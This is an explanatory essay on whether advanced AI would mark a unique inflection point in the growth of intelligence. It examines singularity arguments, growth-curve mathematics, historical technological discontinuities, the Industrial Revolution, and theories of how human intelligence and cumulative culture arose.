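# Would advanced AI mark a unique inflection point in the growth of intelligence?

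## The claim, its origin and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that can do tasks that otherwise require human thought. Most current systems do this by learning from data. Some people claim that such machines make the present a one-time turning point in the history of intelligence. This claim belongs to a family of ideas called the technological singularity, in which machines smarter than people would speed up change until human affairs no longer followed their old course. It is more specific than most of these ideas because it also concerns how slowly knowledge accumulated before humans existed and whether there could ever be nothing left to learn.

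### The argument in four premises

1. For nearly all of Earth's history, nothing on the planet accumulated knowledge quickly.
2. Humans began to do so very recently.
3. Learning machines could soon acquire most of what humans have not yet learned.
4. There is only so much to learn, so this rise can happen only once.

Conclusion: the present is a unique inflection point in the growth of intelligence.

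Each part of the conclusion depends on different premises. The part about "the present" depends on the rise having begun very recently (premise 2) and being nearly complete soon (premise 3). If both are true, the middle of the rise is somewhere near today, at least on the scale of Earth's history. If machines instead need ten million years to learn the rest, the middle is far in the future.

"Inflection point" can loosely mean any sharp upturn, and the contrast between slow ages and fast ones (premises 1 to 3) is enough to support the claim in that sense. In its strict sense, the term means the point where a curve stops accelerating and starts decelerating. A curve that never slows has no such point, so the claim in this sense also depends on the limit in premise 4.

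"Unique" covers both past and future. Premise 1 rules out an earlier rise, and premise 4 rules out a later one. Premise 4 claims both that the number of learnable things is finite and that whoever learns them keeps them. The second claim is needed because a civilisation that lost its knowledge could go through the same rise again.

### Intelligence, knowledge and what is learnable

Intelligence, in this argument, is the ability to learn and to use what one has learned to reach goals across many kinds of task. Knowledge is everything true and usable that some learner has already found out and kept. Learnable knowledge is the wider set of everything true and usable that some physically possible learner could find out from evidence, calculation or experiment. The number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head on the day he died was a definite number, but it is not learnable if no trace of it survives.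 If the total of learnable knowledge is finite, that total is called the knowledge ceiling, or K.

All four premises are about knowledge, but the conclusion is about intelligence. A newborn has intelligence but very little knowledge, and a library stores knowledge without being intelligent. A machine might also keep getting quicker and cleverer long after it had run out of new things to discover. The conclusion therefore follows only if "growth of intelligence" means growth in what intelligent beings have learned.

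Drawing a curve of intelligence also requires a scale, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against the assumption that all intelligent beings fit, even roughly, on a single line from less to more. On this view, superb performance on one kind of task doesn't justify inferring broad capacity elsewhere. Knowledge has no agreed unit either. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg cites Rescher's law, a rule of thumb that first-rate scientific findings grow only with the logarithm of the investment in science, while second-rate findings may grow in proportion to it. If spending rises exponentially, a count of first-rate findings therefore gives a straight line, while a count of second-rate findings gives an exponential. Placing an inflection point on a curve of knowledge thus depends on first choosing what to count.

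### Where the idea comes from

The expectation that machines would overtake people is about as old as the electronic computer. In 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing said that once a machine method of thinking had started, it would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

The word "singularity" entered this debate through an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). In one sentence, Ulam recalls a conversation with his friend and fellow mathematician about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer live in familiar ways. (In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, for instance by growing to infinity.) The sentence doesn't mention thinking machines. Just before it, Ulam quotes von Neumann's worry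 that people might one day lose their curiosity about science, which would end the growth of knowledge in a quite different way.

The British statistician I. J. Good linked evolution to machine intelligence in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He remarked that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only a million passed in human form. He concluded that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times as much, and one with a baby Newton's only a small percentage more than that. People could educate the baby Newton machine, teach it how it was built and ask it for a better design. Science would then advance "explosively", meaning far faster than any science ever had. His guess for the date was 1978. He also thought it "odds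 on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling, though this leaves open whether knowledge has one.

Good's best-known statement came a few years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), a chapter that later writers usually date to 1965. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. A widely quoted passage, which Vinge (1993) reproduces in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, defines this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Good argued that, since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought this would more likely than not happen within the twentieth century.

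The comparison with human origins comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who expected a change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth" and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because solutions have to be tested in the real world. Humans can run a "what if" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection does. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would leave the human past as far behind as humans left the other animals. This argument is close to premises 1 to 3.

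Vinge's essay does not include Premise 4. He saw no reason why progress would not keep producing still more intelligent beings at still shorter intervals. He did discuss the end of progress that the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted, but he treated it as the alternative to the Singularity, the outcome if nobody managed to automate the design work and hardware levelled off. In the four-premise argument, a levelling-off is the second half of the event itself.

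Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who works in Switzerland, put the recency of human history into numbers. Schmidhuber (2012), in *When creative machines overtake man*, told a Lausanne audience that 40,000 years of history dominated by *Homo sapiens* would converge around 2040, a date he calls Omega. He starts 40,000 years before Omega, with modern humans spreading from Africa, and keeps taking a quarter of the remaining time:

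- 10,000 years before: agriculture and the first villages
- 2,500 years before: the ancient Greeks and the founding of major religions
- about 625 years before: printing and the beginnings of the scientific revolution
- about 156 years before: the combustion engine and the start of the population explosion
- about 40 years before: the World Wide Web and cheap computers
- about 10 years before: still in the future when he spoke

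Five years later, in *Falling Walls*, an essay on Scientific American's blog network, Schmidhuber compared the coming step to the invention of life over 3.5 billion years ago. He added that only computability and physics would limit self-improving machines. But his view gives little support to the claim that this step is unique, because in both texts he calls humanity a step, but not the last, on the universe's path to higher complexity.

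The most quoted recent version comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. In his convocation speech at the University of Toronto on 6 June 2025, quoted at length in Shimabukuro (2025), he told graduates that they live in "the most unusual time ever" and that AI will one day do everything people can do. He argued that the brain is a biological computer, so a digital computer should be able to do the same things. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*, he added that AI could learn anything that he or anyone in the audience could learn. He expected this to take three, five or maybe ten years, with extremely fast progress afterwards "for some time at least".

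If the step from brain to computer is sound, it shows that a machine could match a human learner. But Premise 3 is about things no human has learned yet. Matching humans would not be enough to learn those things; machines would also need to be faster, more numerous or more capable. Sutskever's phrase "for some time at least" allows for a slowdown but does not predict one.

A bolder version of the claim appeared in 2026. David Silver, a leading researcher at Google DeepMind, left to found a London company called Ineffable Intelligence (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*). In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, his backers at the venture-capital firm Sequoia, describe the goal as a "superlearner" that "discovers all knowledge directly through its own experience". This strengthens premise 3 by replacing "most" with "all". Because the description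 comes from investors, it is evidence of little beyond what a well-connected laboratory hopes to build.

### Nine meanings of "singularity"

With so many authors using one word, the meanings multiplied. Anders Sandberg, then at the University of Oxford, sorted the literature and found nine:

- A. Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it.
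- B. Self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the development of still better technology.
- C. Intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop.
- D. Emergence of superintelligence: something smarter than humans comes into being.
- E. Prediction horizon: nobody can foresee the future from present knowledge and experience.
- F. Phase transition: the world shifts to a new form of organisation, for example with artificial minds succeeding humanity.
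- G. Complexity disaster: growing interconnection raises payoffs and instability together, until a crisis changes the dynamics.
- H. Inflexion point: growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is where acceleration turns into deceleration.
- I. Infinite progress: the rate of progress in some field becomes infinite in finite time. Sandberg finds few people, if any, who think this plausible.

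Only H is an inflection point in the strict sense, and it falls outside the three groupings Sandberg regards as the main ones (accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence). He associates H with the forecaster Theodore Modis and a list of frequently asked questions from the Extropians, a futurist movement. He puts Good under C and Vinge under E, and Schmidhuber's shrinking intervals are a case of A. Quoting Good, Vinge or Schmidhuber in support of a unique inflection point therefore attributes to them a claim they did not make.

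Sandberg mentions historical uniqueness separately, as one of several features that people take to be the point of the idea. An event could fit any of the first eight descriptions and still have a precedent or a successor.

### Three ways to grow

The dispute over these meanings is partly about the shape of a curve. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Logistic growth starts out exponential and flattens towards a ceiling.

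Exponential and hyperbolic growth both come from one equation in Sandberg's survey. Let X be the amount of something and let its growth per unit of time be gX^φ, where g is a constant and φ (phi) measures how strongly growth depends on X. If φ = 1, growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date T. When φ = 2, for example, X follows the hyperbola X = C/(T − t), where C is a constant and t is the current time. Logistic growth needs a different equation, in which growth per unit of time is rX(K − X), with r a constant and K the ceiling. When X is small, K − X stays close to K and growth is nearly exponential. As X nears K, growth slows towards zero.

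In the table, all three quantities start at 1. The exponential one doubles every period, the hyperbolic one grows toward infinity as it nears period 8, and the logistic one has a ceiling of 65.

| Period | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 | 13 |
| 6 | 64 | 4 | **32.5 (inflection point)** |
| 7 | 128 | 8 | 43.3 |
| 8 | 256 | infinite | 52 |
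| 10 | 1,024 | no value | 61.2 |
| 12 | 4,096 | no value | 64 |

The hyperbolic column trails the others for most of its length. Its first doubling takes four periods, the next takes two and the one after that takes one. Schmidhuber's chapters of history shorten in a similar way, each lasting a quarter as long as the one before. He calls the pattern exponential, but intervals that shrink by a constant factor towards a fixed date are characteristic of hyperbolic growth, because anything that rose by the same factor at each of his steps would be infinite in 2040. The main weakness is the choice of steps. Sandberg warns that records are fuller for recent times, that recent events look more dramatic, and that cherry-picking is easy. One of his examples is Gerald Hawkins's "mindstep equation", which also quarters each interval, converges on 2053 and rests on five data points.

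Neither the exponential nor the hyperbolic column contains an inflection point, since both get steeper for as long as they have values. The logistic column has exactly one, at half the ceiling. Logistic growth is proportional to the product of X and K − X, which always add up to K, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. In the table, the quantity gains 9.2 between periods 2 and 4, then 19.5, 19.5 and 9.2 over the next three intervals.

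"Fastest" there means the largest absolute gain. The percentage growth rate on a logistic curve falls from the start, reaching about half its initial value by the inflection point. Early on, the fall is too small for someone living then, with imperfect measurements, to tell whether the curve is exponential or logistic. At period 2, for example, the exponential quantity is 4 and the logistic one is 3.8.

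## What would make a period a unique turning point

Calling AI an inflection point in the growth of intelligence can mean two things. On the upturn reading, AI starts a lasting period of much faster growth. On the midpoint reading, growth is fastest around now and will slow as it nears the knowledge ceiling. Rapid growth today fits both readings, so people can easily confuse evidence for one with evidence for the other.

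### Opposite futures

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. If human knowledge followed such a curve and today were its inflection point, knowledge could never grow to more than double its current level.

The upturn reading requires far more growth than that. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI will bring it, but he says most of his opponents envision a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He is discussing growth in intelligence, not knowledge. A thousandfold rise, which is about ten doublings, would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, or about twenty years with a doubling every two years.

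The readings also imply different histories for the percentage growth rate. If today is the midpoint of a logistic curve, the rate should have been falling all along, whereas on the upturn reading it should be much higher than it used to be. So a rate that keeps climbing is evidence against a midpoint today, at least if the curve is a plain logistic.

A real quantity can go through an upturn and then, much later, a midpoint. Thorstad's example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous model from 1960 extended the accelerating curve and predicted an infinite population in 2026. The acceleration up to 1960 was real, but it did not continue as the model assumed, and a 2019 United Nations projection shows the population leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

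Whether the present is a turning point also depends on how long a period counts as "now". In Sandberg's logistic version of the singularity, the inflection point stands for the whole transition from a pre-technological state to a maximally advanced one, which is brief only by historical standards. If people today know 1% of what is learnable, knowledge has to grow fiftyfold to reach the midpoint, and that growth would look like an upturn to those living through it. The midpoint could still be "now" on a scale of billions of years, but it might not be on a scale of decades. Sandberg adds that other forms of value could keep growing after knowledge levels off, so even a true midpoint would not mean that everything slows down.

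### Five tests and the evidence they need

Five tests can turn "unique turning point" into something that evidence could confirm or refute.

1. Lasting change: the growth rate changes by a large factor and stays changed. This needs measurements in the same unit from well before and well after the change, and a decision about how large is large.
2. Slowdown: acceleration turns into deceleration. This needs a fall in absolute gains that is too long and too deep to be noise, or else an independent estimate of the ceiling.
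3. New mechanism: a new way of storing, passing on or processing information appears. Here the evidence is a description of how the mechanism works and of what earlier ones could not do.
4. Advance choice: the change shows up in a data series that someone chose before knowing the result. This needs a dated record of the choice.
5. No equal: no earlier or later event is of the same kind and size. This needs a search of the past under one fixed definition, plus some reason why the event could not happen again.

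An upturn must pass the test of lasting change to count as an inflection point, while a midpoint must pass the slowdown test. No single date can pass both on the same curve, because gains cannot start to shrink for good just as growth becomes permanently faster. Under either reading, the point must also pass the fifth test to be unique.

People can mistake steady progress for a lasting change in the rate of growth. Sandberg describes a simple model, due to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence improves by the same amount every year. People barely notice differences between systems far below the human level, but they notice small differences near it, so steady progress would look like a long standstill followed by a sudden leap. A turning point should therefore be identified by measuring the growth rate, not by how surprised people were.

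The new mechanism test doesn't require a growth curve. One example of a new mechanism is what systems theorists call a metasystem transition, in which separate systems combine into a larger one with a new level of control over them, as single cells did in the first many-celled organisms. Sandberg calls this model largely qualitative. Biologists have stricter criteria for what they call major transitions in evolution. A new mechanism could appear long before growth changes, or without any such change, so passing this test does not guarantee passing the first one.

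### Jumps in technology and changes of pace

The largest attempt to count abrupt changes in technology is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020), by the research group AI Impacts. It aimed to provide a baseline for judging whether AI would progress in jumps. It defines a discontinuity as progress far above what the past trend would predict, and measures its size in years. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now raises it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

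The group called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. In 38 trends, it found 88 jumps of at least ten years, of which 39 were large. Many of them were in data so patchy that the trend itself was uncertain. Only ten events produced a large jump that the researchers also judged to be a clear break with the past:

- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
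- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge in New York
- the Paris Gun, a German long-range weapon of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987

The researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they call their figures a loose upper bound on how often technology jumps in general. Even so, the list suggests that a century-sized jump is a poor sign of a one-time turning point. The ten events include a bridge, and nine of them happened in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

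The definition also doesn't require lasting change. A discontinuity is a jump in level, and growth can return to its old pace afterwards, or stop. Grace's summary of the project, *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), gives the pyramids as an example. The tallest structures took seven thousand years to go from five metres to thirteen, then reached 146.5 metres in about another century. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

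The reverse happened with the printing press. Grace did not find a clear jump in the number of books at that time, but AI Impacts found that the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43. The first test is meant to detect this kind of change, which a search for jumps alone would have missed. Still, jumps and changes of pace often come together. Grace counted 15 trends in which the growth rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a sudden leap in AI performance would be evidence, though not proof, that faster progress will follow.

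The size of a jump can depend on the growth curve it is measured against. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they were growing hyperbolically. Since either curve could be defended after the fact, researchers need to choose both the curve and the data in advance.

AI Impacts also looked at two trends in AI, and neither had a jump of more than ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest from 2010 to 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network, won and helped start the current AI boom. But the contest had only two earlier years of results to compare AlexNet with, so the earlier trend is based on very little data.

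### Why a turning point shows only afterwards

Writing about the course of lives and societies, the sociologist Andrew Abbott argued in *On the Concept of Turning Point* (1997) that a turning point connects two stable stretches, so nobody can identify it until the second has lasted long enough to count as a new course. If past and present data were enough, he wrote, "algorithms locating turning points could beat the stock market" (quoted at length in the blog post *turning points*, 2021). A trader who sees a price fall for three days cannot tell from that whether the long rise is over.

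Abbott defines a turning point as a bend between two relatively straight stretches. What looks straight depends on the scale of the graph. On an ordinary scale, a logistic curve doesn't bend at its inflection point, where it changes from bending upwards to bending downwards. On a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line, the same curve rises steadily, bends around the midpoint and then runs flat, which fits Abbott's definition well. Hyperbolic growth bends throughout on both scales, so it has no turning point in his sense, however fast it becomes.

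*Conceptualizing Turning Points in Socio-economic Trajectories* (Legewie and Tucci, 2019), a study of German careers, accepts the point about hindsight but objects to Abbott's more formal idea that turning points are the highs and lows of a mathematical function. A high may be just one peak in a repeating cycle, and some profound changes, such as a move into a completely different occupation, need not produce a high or a low in anything. The first objection matters for the midpoint reading, because a few years of slower progress in AI could be a pause before the next rise. The second is a good reason to test separately for new mechanisms.

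It can take a long time to see that growth has passed an inflection point. For example, a logistic curve that starts at 1 and has a ceiling of 65 might reach its midpoint, which is its inflection point, at period 6. Someone who measures it every two periods first sees the gains shrink at period 10, when the curve has reached 94% of its ceiling. Measuring more often would shorten the delay, and noise in the data would lengthen it.

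An upturn is easier to see early but just as hard to confirm. The blog essay *Turning points* (2008) observes that a change announced as a turning point often makes no difference. When Nguyen Van Thieu took office in South Vietnam in 1967, people announced a new era, but the old policies continued.

Good data can show that a particular growth rate has risen, by how much and for how long. It can also rule out some claims, since a series whose growth rate hasn't changed has had no upturn so far. But nobody can yet say that a new rate will last, so it can't be reported as fact that the present is a turning point.

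Abbott's argument applies to people who look only at the curve, so it doesn't rule out forecasting a turning point from other evidence. Grace gives the example of the intercontinental missile. An unpowered projectile has to fly at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, while the planes that made the crossing managed a few hundred. Rockets were also improving faster than planes. Someone who knew this could plausibly have predicted that the speed record for delivering weapons across the ocean would jump as soon as rockets had the range. A forecast about AI can similarly rest on knowledge of how the machines learn and what limits them, though it remains a forecast until the new course has lasted.

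### The Industrial Revolution as a trial case

The Industrial Revolution, Britain's shift to machines and steam power from about 1760, is a fair case on which to try the tests. Most people consider it a turning point, and it happened long enough ago to judge in hindsight.

If the measure is lasting change, growth during the Industrial Revolution was slower than its reputation suggests. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates productivity in England from 1250 to 1870, allowing for the plagues that raised wages by shrinking the population. It finds no productivity growth before 1600, growth of 2% a decade between 1600 and 1800, and growth of 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. The increase from 2% to 5% cuts the time productivity takes to double from about 350 years to about 140.

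The Industrial Revolution passes this test, but only by a modest margin in English productivity, where the speedup was about two and a half times. Book production sped up almost as much after printing. If the threshold is low enough for the Industrial Revolution to pass comfortably, other events will pass too, and its uniqueness becomes harder to defend. The change did last, though. According to an essay for the Hoover Institution based on the same research, the vast majority of people in the early nineteenth century lived in what would now count as extreme poverty, compared with less than 10% today, mainly because of economic growth.

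The Industrial Revolution fails the slowdown test, because English productivity was still growing at the higher rate in the last decades of the estimates. The expected levelling-off of world population is weak evidence that the period was a midpoint, since it comes two centuries later and in a different series. The Industrial Revolution was an upturn, and any midpoint it may have was nowhere near 1800.

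The Industrial Revolution probably fails the new mechanism test, which many people would consider essential for AI. Steam engines turn heat into motion, and they don't store or pass on information. Printing does both, but it had arrived some three centuries earlier. The first transatlantic telegraph cable put the speed of short messages more than 2,000 years ahead of its trend, by AI Impacts' measure, but that was in 1858, long after growth had picked up. So a large and lasting change in growth doesn't need a new way of handling information.

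Whether the Industrial Revolution counts as a turning point by a measure chosen in advance depends on the measure. Growth in total output sped up more than growth in productivity, and Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the falling importance of land in production. Real wages stagnated in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries because rapid population growth held them down. Someone who had chosen wages as the measure of progress in 1750 would have seen no turning point for decades, despite a clear one in total output.

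Hindsight also affects the choice of country, since economists study English records from 1250 partly because they know what happened in England later. The March 2021 abstract of *When Did Growth Begin?* gave growth of 4% a decade for 1600 to 1810, twice the later figure. Another version gave 3% up to 1760 and 6% from 1770. All the versions date the start of growth to 1600, but the size and date of the second step changed between drafts. Estimates of a break in the past few years should therefore have wide margins of error, since even estimates of an event two centuries old changed as the research went on.

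The remaining question is whether the Industrial Revolution has an equal. The Hoover essay mentions occasional earlier bursts of growth, but those faded. The rise from zero to 2% a decade around 1600 did last, and starting to grow is arguably a bigger change than growing two and a half times as fast. The economist Robin Hanson also counts the spread of farming as an earlier shift in the pace of growth. The Industrial Revolution therefore has predecessors if the kind of event is defined broadly. A narrow definition, such as "the first growth driven by coal and factories", would make it unique, but almost any event is unique if defined that narrowly.

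The claim about AI has the same problem, regardless of how probable it is that we live at a unique moment. If AI causes a lasting rise in growth, the Industrial Revolution is a precedent, and the present is the latest in a series of upturns. Calling this one unique would require showing that the rise is far larger than any before, that it works through a mechanism that steam and printing lacked, or that it uses up what there is to learn.

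## How recently human intelligence appeared, and what made it different

The appearance of human intelligence is the obvious precedent for AI. Premise 2 of the argument is that humans began to accumulate knowledge very recently, and the dates support this. But the dates don't show what changed in humans, and machines could repeat some of the possible changes more easily than others.

### The history of life as a single year

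Suppose life is 4 billion years old and its history fills one calendar year, with the present at midnight on 31 December. A day then stands for about 11 million years, a minute for about 7,600 and a second for about 127.

| Event | Years ago | Place in the year |
|---|---|---|
| First life (assumed date) | 4 billion | start of 1 January |
| Oldest claimed chemical trace of life | 3.7 billion | 28 January |
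| Oxygen becomes a lasting part of the air | 2.4 to 2.2 billion | late May to mid-June |
| First nervous systems | roughly 600 million | early November |
| Oxygen settles near today's level | 420 to 400 million | late November |
| First primates | roughly 60 million | 26 December |
| Oldest known stone tools | 3.3 million | 4:46 pm on 31 December |
| Genus *Homo* | 2.8 million | 5:52 pm |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | last 39 minutes |
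| Symbolic artefacts | 100,000 | last 13 minutes |
| Farming | 12,000 | last 95 seconds |
| Writing | 5,400 | last 43 seconds |

The dates for oxygen and the oldest trace of life come from *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024). The dates for stone tools, the genus *Homo* and symbolic artefacts come from *Exploring the Psychological Basis for Transitions in the Archaeological Record* (Gabora and Smith, 2019). The other dates are round figures, and the one for nervous systems is especially rough because soft tissue rarely fossilises.

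The 300,000-year figure for *Homo sapiens* is based on fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. Gabora and Smith date anatomically modern humans to between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago, which would reduce the 39 minutes to between 13 and 26, but premise 2 would still hold.

The table also shows that a human brain was not enough for knowledge to grow quickly. On the older date, about 96% of the species' existence had passed before anyone farmed, and 98% before anyone wrote. If "human intelligence" means what one brain can do, it is hundreds of thousands of years old. If it means the rapid accumulation of knowledge, it is much younger. (The calendar shows how recent these events are, not the shape of a growth curve.)

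### A larger primate brain

One account of what changed is that the human brain is a scaled-up version of an ordinary primate brain. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel reports that it has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected in a primate brain of that size. She dissolves brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, counts the nuclei in small samples and estimates the total from those counts.

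Neuron counts also help explain why the animals with the largest brains aren't the cleverest. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex has about 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in a human's.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) concludes that most of the difference between human and chimpanzee intelligence comes from the brain's algorithms, or how it processes information, rather than its size. A human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and natural selection can change an organ's size quickly. If enlarging an ape's brain fourfold were enough to make a human, the change should have taken much less than five million years.

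The fossil record also suggests that brain size alone does not explain what made human intelligence different. *Homo erectus* had about 75% of the brain volume of modern humans but left no comparable symbolic culture, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today. When ornaments, elaborate burials and specialised tools spread from about 100,000 years ago, overall skull capacity was not increasing, although Gabora and Smith report that a region at the front of the brain grew.

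Gabora and Smith suggest how brain size could still have mattered earlier. A brain with more neurons can store each memory in more detail, which makes two memories more likely to share a feature, so that one can call up the other. Someone who has watched a leaf float on a lake might then think of a raft. They describe their account as speculative, and it is hard to see how stone tools could confirm it.

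### Knowledge that outlives its owner

The rival account puts the main change outside the individual brain. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attribute human success mainly to cumulative culture, which is knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that when an animal of another species dies, everything it learned is lost and only its genes carry over, whereas humans pass on part of what they have learned. This overstates the difference, since some other animals also pass on learned behaviour, but none accumulates much.

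Equally clever populations can end up knowing very different amounts, depending on how much each generation passes on. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and hands down a fixed share of everything it knows. If the share is zero, no generation knows more than one unit. With a share of 50%, the total levels off at two units. With 90% it levels off at ten, and with 99% at a hundred.

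Culture can also change brains. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich describes a feedback loop in which useful know-how gives an evolutionary advantage to people who are better at learning from others, and their descendants then build up more know-how. The two accounts are therefore compatible, and the dispute is over how much each contributed.

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same battery of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half, who had not yet learned to read or gone to school. The apes lived in sanctuaries and were aged 3 to 21, and the battery took five hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*. Some tests were about the physical world, such as keeping track of hidden objects, comparing quantities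 and choosing a tool that works. Others were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution, understanding a pointing finger and working out what someone is trying to do.

The children outscored both the chimpanzees and the orangutans only on the social tests, where the children were right about 74% of the time and the apes between 33% and 36%. On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees were both right about 68% of the time, and the orangutans about 59%. If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better than both species on both kinds of test.

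This result supports the cultural account. Children of that age already have brains more than twice as large as a chimpanzee's, yet they were no better at handling objects. They were better at learning from other people.

The social tests may have favoured the children, though. The experimenters were humans, so the apes had to read the signals of another species, while the children had grown up among people who talked and pointed. The study also can't explain why human adults are so far ahead of apes in physical reasoning. Teaching might account for that, but so might brain growth after age two.

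Even a fair test on living children can't show which difference came first. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, a forum comment, argues that human genes have been adapting to culture for around ten thousand generations, so any unusual human trait today may be a result of culture rather than its original cause. Children's skill at learning from others, for example, could have evolved long after their ancestors began to depend on such learning.

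In *The Importance of Being Educable* (2024), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposes a capacity that underlies both accounts, which he calls educability. An educable being can generalise from its own experience, take in knowledge that others state explicitly, and combine and apply what it has learned in both ways. A rat that learns which lever gives food has the first ability. A student uses all three when she reads that heat expands metal, remembers that a jar lid is stuck, and runs hot water over it.

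Valiant defines educability by the information processing it requires, so the definition doesn't limit it to brains. Educability also fits the long delay in the timeline, because people who can learn physics from a teacher still can't do so until someone has worked the physics out. But the concept only describes what humans can do, without identifying what change in the brain made it possible or when that change happened.

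### The argument from hominid evolution

Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue that small changes to a brain can bring large gains. He asks how much a mind gains from an effort to improve it. If each gain takes ten times as much effort as the one before, a machine trying to improve itself soon gets stuck. He argues that the evolution of the hominids, meaning humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees, shows no such pattern.

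His first piece of evidence is the modest growth in hardware. *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, without needing a brain a hundred times as large. This counts against the view, held by some people, that every further step in intelligence requires exponentially more computing power.

He then considers the human brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19%, and more thinking brought little further benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain and the saved energy would go to something else, such as the immune system. But brains grew over hominid evolution, so better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light.

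Yudkowsky's third piece of evidence is the timing. By his figures, evolution took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and another 1.8 million to get to *Homo sapiens*. If improvements had been getting drastically harder, the second step should have taken longer than the first. He admits that this comparison depends on which fossils are chosen as markers, and that nobody has measured how much more intelligent each species was than the last.

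He therefore checks this against population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of size N. With an advantage of 3% and a population of half a million, the chance is 6% and the spread takes 875 generations, or some 22,000 years if a generation lasts 25. With an advantage a hundred times smaller, the spread would take over two million years, and the mutation would die out more than 99.9% of the time. Mutations that improved the brain must therefore have brought substantial benefits, or hominids would hardly have changed.

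The conclusion is only that returns did not fall steeply. Yudkowsky accepts that selection for intelligence probably became stronger, so brains could have improved faster without becoming any easier to improve. Fitness is also an imperfect measure of ability. If hominids competed to mate with whoever seemed slightly cleverer, a tiny mental advantage could have led to many more offspring, a benefit that doesn't apply to a machine working on a scientific problem.

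Another of his arguments is weaker. He says that if returns had diminished strongly, other species should have been close behind humans, just as millions of species are poisonous and none dominates the use of poison. But modern humans did have close competitors, including the Neanderthals, and researchers still debate whether modern humans drove them to extinction. If modern humans did, the gap between humans and chimpanzees is weak evidence about returns, because it exists only after humans removed their closer competitors.

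### Whether the same gain can happen twice

Robin Hanson agrees that the changes to the brain were modest, but he emphasizes culture. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he says a human who had never had the benefit of culture wouldn't be much better than a chimpanzee. Learning from others requires watching closely, matching someone's movements to one's own and controlling one's hands and voice precisely. In his view, small improvements in these abilities took humans past a threshold, and culture then produced the rest of their advantage. He sees no sign of a new brain architecture, though he says clear evidence of one would change his mind.

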